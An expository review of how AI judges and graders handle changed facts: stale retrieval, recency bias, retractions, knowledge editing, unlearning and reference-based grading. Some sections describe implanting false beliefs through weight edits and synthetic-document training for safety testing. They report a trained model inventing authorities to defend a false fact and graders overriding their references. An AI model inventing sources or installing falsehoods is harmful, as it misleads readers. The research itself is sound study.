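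The table compares two sets of three passages, each of which includes the current fact. In the first set, the other two passages cover a similar subject but don't answer the question. In the second, an outdated version of the fact replaces one of those two. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Right, no outdated passage | Right, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
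|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, despite the dates and the instruction. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect in the stored memories of AI agents. When an obsolete entry replaced an unrelated one, every answer that became wrong as a result gave the obsolete value.

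The order of the passages also mattered, but differently for each model. Ouyang and colleagues scored models by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.9 with the newer one first and 61.0 with it last. Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.8 with the newer one first and 61.5 with it last. Developers would have to find the best order for each model separately.

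Filtering out old pages can also remove correct information. When the researchers made their search engine favor recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated document among the first five results fell from 88% to 50%. The share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%, because an article that nobody has edited for years may still be right.

An outdated document can make a model change a correct answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. GPT-5.5 got 83 medical answers right without an outdated document, but 74 of those became wrong when it was given one. Four open models lost between 66% and 91% of their correct answers in medicine and between 17% and 35% in software.

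The open models' figures partly measure instruction-following, because the prompt called the outdated document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over its own knowledge. When the prompt instead used a neutral heading that gave only the document's year, with no instruction to follow it, one outdated document still overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct medical answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

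Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. They gave four models the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the advice changed and once with a question dated after. The scores below are the percentage-point drop in how often each model gave the old answer, from the earlier date to the later one. A perfect judge would score 100.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
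|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, so its date alone doesn't show whether it has been replaced. The model needs that information from elsewhere. When the end date was stated, the two large models only had to compare dates, and they did so almost perfectly.

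Document stores for AI judges should therefore record when advice stopped applying and what replaced it, much as *post-graph-rag* puts end dates on facts. This works only where the record is complete. Asking the model to spot outdated documents is a poor substitute. A Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

### When the newest source is wrong

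The simplest remedy, telling judges to trust the newest source, usually works for guidelines because a new edition from the same body replaces the old one. But a new study adds to earlier studies rather than replacing them, and how far it should move the verdict depends on how strong it is.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by L, where L is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if earlier trials leave a 10% chance that a drug works, the earlier odds are 1 to 9, and the new odds are L to 9.

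| New evidence that the drug works | L | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| A rumor that would spread equally well either way | 1 | 10% |
| A small, poorly controlled study | 2 | 18% |
| A large randomized trial | 50 | 85% |

In all three cases, a judge that always follows the newest source would rate the drug as effective. In spring 2020, it would have rated hydroxychloroquine as effective based on the small French study. It would have reversed that verdict after the RECOVERY trial in June, then reversed it again as soon as another weak study favored the drug.

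Models have been poor at this kind of weighing. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from Cochrane reviews. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest, reached the reviewers' conclusion 62% of the time. All the models gave too much weight to low-quality findings, and they did worse when the studies disagreed with the review's overall conclusion. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

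A preference for new sources also lets people promote a false claim just by putting a recent date on it. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) put made-up publication dates on passages and had seven models rank them by relevance. Some passages moved by up to 95 places. When models chose between two equally relevant passages, the dates reversed up to 25% of their choices on average.

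Warning a model about a bad source may not cancel this effect. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite answers. The models followed the newer source more consistently than they discounted a source marked as unreliable. The data were artificial, and the newer source was always right in the recency test, so the worrying result is how little the signs of unreliability helped.

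The newest source can also give the wrong answer when the question is about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, found that a model with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones when it had to apply the law as it stood before an amendment. The study's other comparisons showed no significant advantage for recent law, so the bias may come more from the search than from the model.

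Retractions are a different problem because they withdraw a finding without necessarily replacing it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used in training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without web access about 161 high-profile retracted articles, and they classified between 82% and 88% as not retracted. A judge should therefore check whether a study has been retracted before relying on it, even if no later study contradicts it.

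A good test would reward a judge for changing its verdict only when it should. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the same question with either a verified update, a plausible but false update, or insufficient evidence. Researchers would vary the dates and sources while keeping the possible answers the same, and report how often the model changes its answer correctly and how often incorrectly. ChronoEvo contains only genuine revisions, so it can't distinguish a judge that weighs new evidence from one that accepts whatever it reads last.

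## Can a changed fact be written into a model's weights?

A model that searches for facts has to find and apply them correctly every time it answers a question. Developers could avoid this by changing the model itself. Training a new model after every election or new guideline would be far too expensive, so researchers have developed *knowledge editing*, which adjusts some of an existing model's weights so that it outputs a new fact. A drift probe could help developers choose which facts to edit.

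### A layer as a store of facts

Many editing methods treat part of the model as a store that maps keys to values. Each layer of a language model contains a block that ends by multiplying a list of numbers, k, by a matrix of weights, W. On this view, k is a *key* that identifies a subject, such as Pennsylvania, and Wk is a *value* that carries what the model has learned about the subject. To change a fact, these methods change W so that the same key produces a different value.

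Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found support for this view in GPT-2 XL. They gave the model 1,000 factual statements and scrambled the subject's name in each, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring them in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

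Their editing method, ROME, first computes the key k by averaging the activations at the end of the subject's name over 50 short random introductions. It then searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer, while changing as little as possible how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally, it replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, records how much the keys of other facts lie along each direction. Of all the matrices W′ for which W′k exactly equals v, the formula gives the one that least changes the values of the other keys.

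Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. We want key (1, 0) to give the value (0, 1). Then Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the rows of the new matrix are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But key (0.6, 0.8), which belongs to some other fact, overlaps with the edited key, so the edit damages that fact by changing its value from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

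*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such damage. It computes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds their *null space*, the directions in which these keys have almost no component. A matrix P then restricts every update to those directions, so the update has almost no effect on the sampled facts.

In the example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to protect. The free direction is perpendicular to it, and P turns the edited key (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). The last column of the table shows the result of restricting ROME's update to this direction.

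| Key | Value before | Value after ROME's update | Value after the restricted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the fact to change | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| (0.6, 0.8), the protected fact | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The edit leaves the protected fact unchanged, but it gets only 64% of the way to its target and now disturbs key (0, 1), which was not protected. A larger update would complete the edit but disturb that key even more. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakness in real models, where the restriction can make an edit less effective if its key has a lot in common with the stored keys.

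AlphaEdit reduces the problem by searching for the best update within the free directions instead of trimming a finished one. It chooses the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖².

The first term makes the new keys K₁ give the new values V₁, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits.

Fang and colleagues reported that after 2,000 edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a success score of 98.9, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once. But with AlphaEdit, the score on facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so other facts can still change.

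### What counts as a successful edit

Researchers usually test four things. The table shows how they might test each one after editing a model to replace Tom Wolf with Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania.

| Test | Question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Who is the governor of Pennsylvania? | Josh Shapiro |
| Paraphrase | Who heads Pennsylvania's state government? | Josh Shapiro |
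| Unrelated facts | Who is the governor of Ohio? | The same as before the edit |
| Ripple effects | What was the last office that Pennsylvania's governor held before this one? | State attorney general |

A method can pass the first test and fail the others. Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, limiting how far any weight could move. The model then gave the new answer to the original question 92.3% of the time, but to a paraphrase only 47.2% of the time.

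Early success scores were also too high because the tests made the task easier. Many used *teacher forcing*, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm" before it predicts the second word, even if it would have started with a different name. The tests also cut off the model's output at the length of the correct answer.

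In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed these aids one by one. They used 3,000 questions and applied each edit to a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Question comes with ordinary instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
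| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model grades the answer as right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest drop came from letting the models generate text until they stopped on their own. Edited models often gave the right answer but then continued past it. One kept repeating Röntgen's name, and another correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". This would do little harm to a judge whose software reads only a one-word verdict, but it would spoil the explanations that readers need.

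The six editing methods in the study had an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. Two of them scored only 1.2% and 21.6%, which lowers the average considerably. ROME reached 58.5%, but that is still far too low for a judge that has to state the current facts.

### Thousands of edits in a row

A judge's developers would have to keep editing the same model as the world changed. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to one model, one after another, the average success rate across editing methods fell to about 9%. Finetuning still succeeded 40% of the time, while the other methods averaged about 3%.

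In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested much longer sequences of edits. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into a test called WikiBigEdit, with 506,035 question-answer pairs. ROME and MEMIT ruined Llama 2 within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edited weights separate from the originals, lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to the unedited model's level.

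Two simpler approaches did better. In one, the researchers stored the new questions and answers in a database and gave the model the two closest matches. The model then answered the original questions almost perfectly and rephrased ones with 79% accuracy, taking at most twice as long. The test made retrieval easy, though, because the database contained the exact questions and their answers. A judge searching the web has to deal with outdated and conflicting pages.

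The other approach was further training with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. It worked well for about the first 100,000 updates, then got worse. Blending the new matrices with the earlier ones after each batch of updates kept performance stable for the full half million updates.

Ripple effects remained a problem. Some questions required two updates, such as "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?" (Apple, because of the iPod). The retrieval system found both updates for only 10% of these questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them.

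WikiBigEdit also mixes changed facts with old ones that volunteers had only just added to Wikidata, such as who taught the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. Adding a missing fact to a model is probably easier than replacing one that it learned from thousands of documents.

Newer methods cope better with long sequences of edits. *EvoEdit* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) edits models with whole paragraphs, averaging 142 words, instead of single facts. It adds random noise to the model's representation of each paragraph during training so that the model doesn't just memorize the wording. It then blends the most important weights with those of the original model and of the model before the latest edit. The table shows how closely the wording of answers matched the correct answers after 2,000 edits (100 is a perfect match).

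| Model | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Finetuning | EvoEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.5 | 19.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Both models performed worse with AlphaEdit than with no editing. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it accepts only single facts, which the researchers extracted from the paragraphs with error-prone software. Ordinary finetuning didn't need this step. It came close to EvoEdit on Llama 3 and beat it on GPT-2, so EvoEdit's added complexity isn't always worthwhile.

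*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) presents GLIME, a method that trains the model on each new fact together with a few earlier edits so that it doesn't forget them. GLIME also trains on pairs of good and bad answers to unrelated questions to preserve the model's general writing ability. Each new edit avoids the directions that earlier edits used. The researchers made all the edits in a collection of linked facts to Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, before testing it.

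| Test | AlphaEdit | GLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with teacher forcing | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| Success, in the model's own words | 60.4% | 83.0% |
| Paraphrase, in the model's own words | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Unrelated facts, in the model's own words | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| Questions that need several facts | 7.9% | 18.4% |

GLIME is clearly the better of the two, but it still failed on more than four fifths of the questions that needed several facts. An AI judge often has to answer such questions. Checking a claim about "the governor's former employer", for example, requires two facts, who the governor is and where that person used to work.

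LightEdit, described in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), avoids the damage by leaving the weights unchanged. It stores each new fact as a sentence in an external memory. A small classifier decides which stored facts are relevant to a question, and the system adds those to the prompt. It also lowers the probability of the first word, or part of a word, of the model's old answer. On a test built around ripple effects, LightEdit scored 96% on paraphrases and 99.8% on unrelated facts, compared with 48% and 29% for AlphaEdit. LightEdit is a form of retrieval, so its success is further evidence that a changeable fact is easier to manage outside the weights.

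### Keeping the old fact and undoing an edit

Most editing methods aim to replace the old answer, but a judge usually needs to keep it. After the edit about Pennsylvania, the model should still name Wolf as the governor in 2022. ROME makes this difficult because its key depends on the subject and hardly at all on the date. Models like GPT-2 process each word using only that word and the ones before it, so in "Who governed Pennsylvania in 2022?" the year can't affect the key because it comes after the subject. The edited layer produces the new value whatever year follows, and later layers have to detect that the question is about the past.

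LightEdit could make a similar mistake. If its classifier selects the stored fact about Shapiro for a question about 2022, the system will suppress "Wolf", which is the right answer. A better memory would store when each fact began and ended, as the databases with two kinds of time do, and suppress the old answer only for questions about dates after the change.

Few tests would detect this problem. Thede and colleagues mention two datasets, AToKE and ChronoEdit, that test whether edited facts stay consistent over time, but consider both limited in scale and scope. EvoEdit's test includes questions about particular periods and about how long somebody held a job. Because these questions are based on invented paragraphs, they show whether a model learned the dates in a new text but not whether it kept the true history it had learned earlier.

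When the evidence has changed but the world hasn't, the judge needs the date of the evidence as well as the reference time. Editing a model's weights to replace "the drug works" with "the drug doesn't work" records neither.

Findings can be reversed again, so developers need a way to undo an edit. For a single ROME edit, they can save the update and subtract it later. This is less safe after later edits. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second edit makes key (0.6, 0.8) give (1, 0). Subtracting the first edit then makes that key give (1.6, −0.6), because the second edit had compensated for the first. Developers could instead return to an older copy of the model and repeat all the other edits, which takes more work as the number of edits grows. With an external memory, they can delete or redate one entry.

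### How deeply does a model absorb a new fact?

Even a model that gives the new answer may not use it elsewhere. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge its *belief depth*. They measure it in three ways:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
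- *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the fact when told to question it or when another model argues against it.
- *Internal representation* is whether linear probes classify the fact as true.

The researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive prompt, chosen from 20 that Claude had written for each fact. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on generated documents that all treat the fact as true. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts, which the researchers mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

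Prompted models used the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on almost everything, perhaps partly because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single-sentence edits, which AlphaEdit wasn't designed to combine. Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three measures for most of the facts. Asking a reasoning model to think longer made almost no difference, and models sometimes tried to persuade the opponent arguing against the false fact.

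The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is probably because so much else the model has learned depends on the ordinary law. The synthetic documents can explain away only some of the contradictions, such as a conflict with the known length of the year. The claim about cakes, by contrast, conflicts with little besides recipes.

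A standard truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on a smaller Llama model, specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It flagged most of the falsehoods, but missed all of the false claims about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five claims about plausible events before it. The probe may have picked up on the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, so its flagging a claim doesn't prove that the model treats the claim as false.

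Claims about recent events matter most for AI judges, but the good results on them should be read with some caution. The researchers took surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened, which was already plausible to the unedited model. Teaching a model that a surprising event did happen is more useful and may be harder.

The robustness test also rewards behavior that would be bad in a judge. Every implanted fact in the test was false, so a model passed by rejecting its opponent's correct arguments. A judge of changing claims should give up a fact when it meets good evidence against it. If developers train a judge on thousands of documents supporting a finding, the judge may be less likely to accept later studies that overturn the finding.

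### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, 200 to 500 documents that assumed it was true. They trained Qwen3-8B on these documents, with the relevant fact in a special tag at the start of each document. Afterwards, they put new facts in the tag and tested whether the model treated them as its own knowledge.

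The main measure, the *belief rate*, is the share of answers that follow the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model's rate was low mainly because it nearly always said where a fact came from when it followed one. The method was weaker than ordinary synthetic document finetuning when a user pushed back or the fact concerned an event after the model's cutoff.

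The researchers also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's activations. These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag, but in the trained model they came up no more often for false facts than for true ones. A further round of training penalized answers that mentioned the tag. This raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that it also made the rate less trustworthy as a measure, because the model had been trained to score well on it.

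The method was developed for safety tests, in which a model may behave differently if it realizes that its situation is artificial. An AI judge, by contrast, should use a new fact from its prompt and tell the reader where the fact came from, which counts as a failure on this measure. In one example, the trained model invented authorities to support a false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. A reader who knows that facts change could easily find this argument convincing.

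### Removing a retracted claim

When a journal retracts a paper, developers may want to remove a claim from a model without adding another. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers, using models that could already answer most questions about the claims. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and trained the models to forget the answers to one set. A model that had lost a claim should have done worse on the other set too. The table shows the share of exact answers before and after this training. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

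| Model and method | Questions used in training | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, gradient difference | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| Llama 3, gradient difference | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
| Llama 3, preference training | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

*Gradient difference* training lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while preserving the answers to other questions. It mostly taught the models not to answer the questions they were trained on. Preference training, which treats the unwanted answers as bad examples, did carry over to the other questions on Llama 3, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 14 points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying claim in place.

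Forgetting is also the wrong goal for most judges. If a reader asks about a retracted study, a judge with no record of it can't warn them that the journal withdrew it. A retraction doesn't show that the study's claim is false, since other studies may support it. A judge should keep the claim, the retraction and the dates of both, then check what evidence for the claim is left.

### Installing falsehoods

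These methods don't depend on whether the new fact is true. In ROME's formula, v can stand for any answer. Researchers prefer to test editors on false statements, because a model that gives a false answer after an edit can't have learned it from its original training text. Many of the success rates above therefore measure how often an editor got a false statement into the model.

The brittleness of implausible facts gives some protection, but only against claims that few people would believe anyway. Claims such as "the virus is not airborne" are more dangerous, because in March 2020 that was plausible and the World Health Organization supported it. Developers who wrote it into a judge's weights in good faith could have produced a judge that argued against the later evidence. The same brittleness may also affect true updates. The fall of the Assad regime may be hard to write into a model that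 readily treats the regime as still in power.

Somebody who can change a model's weights could corrupt a judge in many other ways, and false web pages can mislead a judge that searches. But a judge that searches can cite the pages it used, which gives readers a chance to notice a bad source. Readers have no source to check when the fact is stored in the weights. Probes are not a reliable safeguard either, since the stricter probe missed most of the plausible falsehoods about particular events.

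Developers who edit a judge's weights should check each update before they install it, and record its source, its dates and who approved it. They should also keep an unedited copy, run both versions on the same large set of claims, and explain every difference in the verdicts. They can find these differences without knowing which verdicts are correct.

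## What does an AI grader do when its reference contradicts what it believes?

Developers don't have to update a grader's weights if they can give it the current answer each time. In *reference-based grading*, a model receives a question, a reference answer from the test's key and the answer to grade. It should return "correct" if the two answers agree, regardless of what it learned in training. If the reference names Josh Shapiro as governor of Pennsylvania, a grader whose training text ended in 2022 should pass "Shapiro" and fail "Wolf".

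A correct reference helps an AI grader a great deal. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, the model gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time. Without it, the model rejected 31% of the correct answers. Its *Cohen's κ*, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.98 with the key to 0.56 without it.

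A grader can also answer the question itself and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this works well when the grader's answer is right, but that the grader penalizes correct answers when its own is wrong. A grader with outdated knowledge would then mark current answers wrong, and it may do so even when given the correct reference.

### Swapping the reference

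Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 graders on questions from four datasets, including FreshQA and SciQ, which contains science exam questions. They made a second reference for each question by replacing the original answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o then wrote one response that gave the original answer and one that gave the wrong answer, and each grader judged both responses against both references.

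One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, and one replacement is Jens Lehmann.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Incorrect |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Correct |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Incorrect |

A grader's accuracy with original references, ACCᵒ, is its average over the first two pairings, and its accuracy with swapped references, ACCˢ, is its average over the last two. The main measure is the gap between them, which is zero for a grader that follows every reference equally well:

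RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ.

Lehmann is a *plausible swap*, a replacement answer that GPT-5 wrote. In a *random swap*, the replacement is the answer to another question that calls for the same type of answer. For the goalkeeper question, it was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The table shows results for random swaps on SciQ, and its last two columns break down the accuracy with swapped references.

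| Grader | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap | Passed answers that matched the swap | Failed answers that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

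GPT-4o's 49.8% came from rejecting about 86% of answers, both those that matched the swapped reference and those that contradicted it, rather than from guessing. It graded as if it required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge. A grader that relied only on its memory would pass Buffon and fail Lehmann whatever the reference, so it would score close to zero with swapped references. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to this, passing 77% of the original answers, which the swapped reference contradicted, and only 47% of the answers that matched the reference.

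As a control, Lee and colleagues took questions that a grader had answered differently from the key, and used the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared. They conclude that graders understand the task and fail only when the reference conflicts with their beliefs. But in this control the original reference conflicts with the grader's answer, and graders followed it about as well as the swapped one, so a conflict alone is not enough to cause the failure. The grader probably also has to be sure of its answer, which is less likely on questions it got wrong.

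Other results support this reading. Gaps were larger when the replacement was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. On FreshQA, they were larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Plausible swaps also produced much smaller gaps than random ones, with GPT-4o's gap falling from 48.7 to 22.0 points on SciQ and from 32.8 to 8.4 on FreshQA.

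A new governor is much more like Lehmann than like Joyce John II, so the random swaps overstate the risk for ordinary updates. The risk is greater when new evidence overturns something that textbooks have repeated for decades. Graders seldom seem to override ordinary references. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the model ignored the reference in favor of its own knowledge, and the check found no other errors.

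### Are more capable graders better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. Their results support this for size alone. On random swaps in SciQ, the gap grew with model size, from 42 points for Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters to 49 with 32 billion and 58 with 72 billion.

The conclusion doesn't hold for capability more broadly. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on all four tests. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which Alibaba trained to think at length before answering, had a gap almost three quarters smaller than the ordinary version's. With reasoning, the smaller Qwen-3-4B's gap fell only from 44 to 40 points, so reasoning may help only when the model is already strong enough.

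Asking an older model to reason step by step does not replace such training. It narrowed GPT-4o's gap on plausible swaps but widened it on SciQ's random swaps, from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had overridden the reference. In one case, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* had been swapped to the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the enemy was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong. Instructing the model to use only the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points.

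In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions along with passages that agreed with the model's beliefs or contradicted them. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. They take this steep decline as a sign that bias in AI graders may grow with frontier models. But GPT-5.2 failed by relying too much on the passage, which is the opposite of the error a grader makes when it rejects its reference.

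A second result from the study is closer to grading. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's beliefs than when it agreed with them. An implausible contradiction resembles a random swap, so the result shows that a recent model's beliefs can still interfere. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such drop among their six models, but their detailed results show drops of 36 and 46 points for two older Qwen models.

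They tested GPT-4o as a grader, not GPT-5.2. On 50 answers, its average κ with two human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The answer agreed but recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. This broke the grading rules, though it may reflect caution about dangerous advice as much as a belief about treating toothaches.

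### Trusting a record with gaps

Newer judges can make the opposite mistake and trust what they are given too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this on RFCs, the numbered documents that define how the internet works. When engineers revise a standard, they publish a new RFC, and a public index records which older one it replaces. A judge that checks citations might receive a record like this, but such records are seldom complete.

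The researchers took 48 replacements from the index and built four test items around each. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, a document about mobile networks, in August 2011.

| Item | Document that the answer cites | Date in the question | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 6312 | October 2026 | Flag as replaced |
| Control | RFC 6342 | October 2026 | Pass |
| Date control | RFC 6312 | Before RFC 6342 existed | Pass |
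| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one amended but did not replace | After the amendment | Pass |

A judge could catch every fault just by objecting to old documents, but it would also wrongly flag the date controls. In a pilot, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters caught 42 of the 48 faults and also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. The decoys test whether a judge objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge said it was objecting because the document had been replaced.

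The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the older and the newer document, but no sentence saying that the newer one replaced the older. In some conditions they also saw a line from the record. When the record was correct, three of the four judges caught all 48 faults and the fourth caught 47, but a simple lookup in the record would also have caught all 48.

The researchers then deleted 24 of the 48 links, so the record listed those replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught and how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged.

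| Judge | Caught, texts only | Caught, with record | Caught, record with warning | Decoys flagged, texts only | Decoys flagged, with record | Decoys flagged, record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

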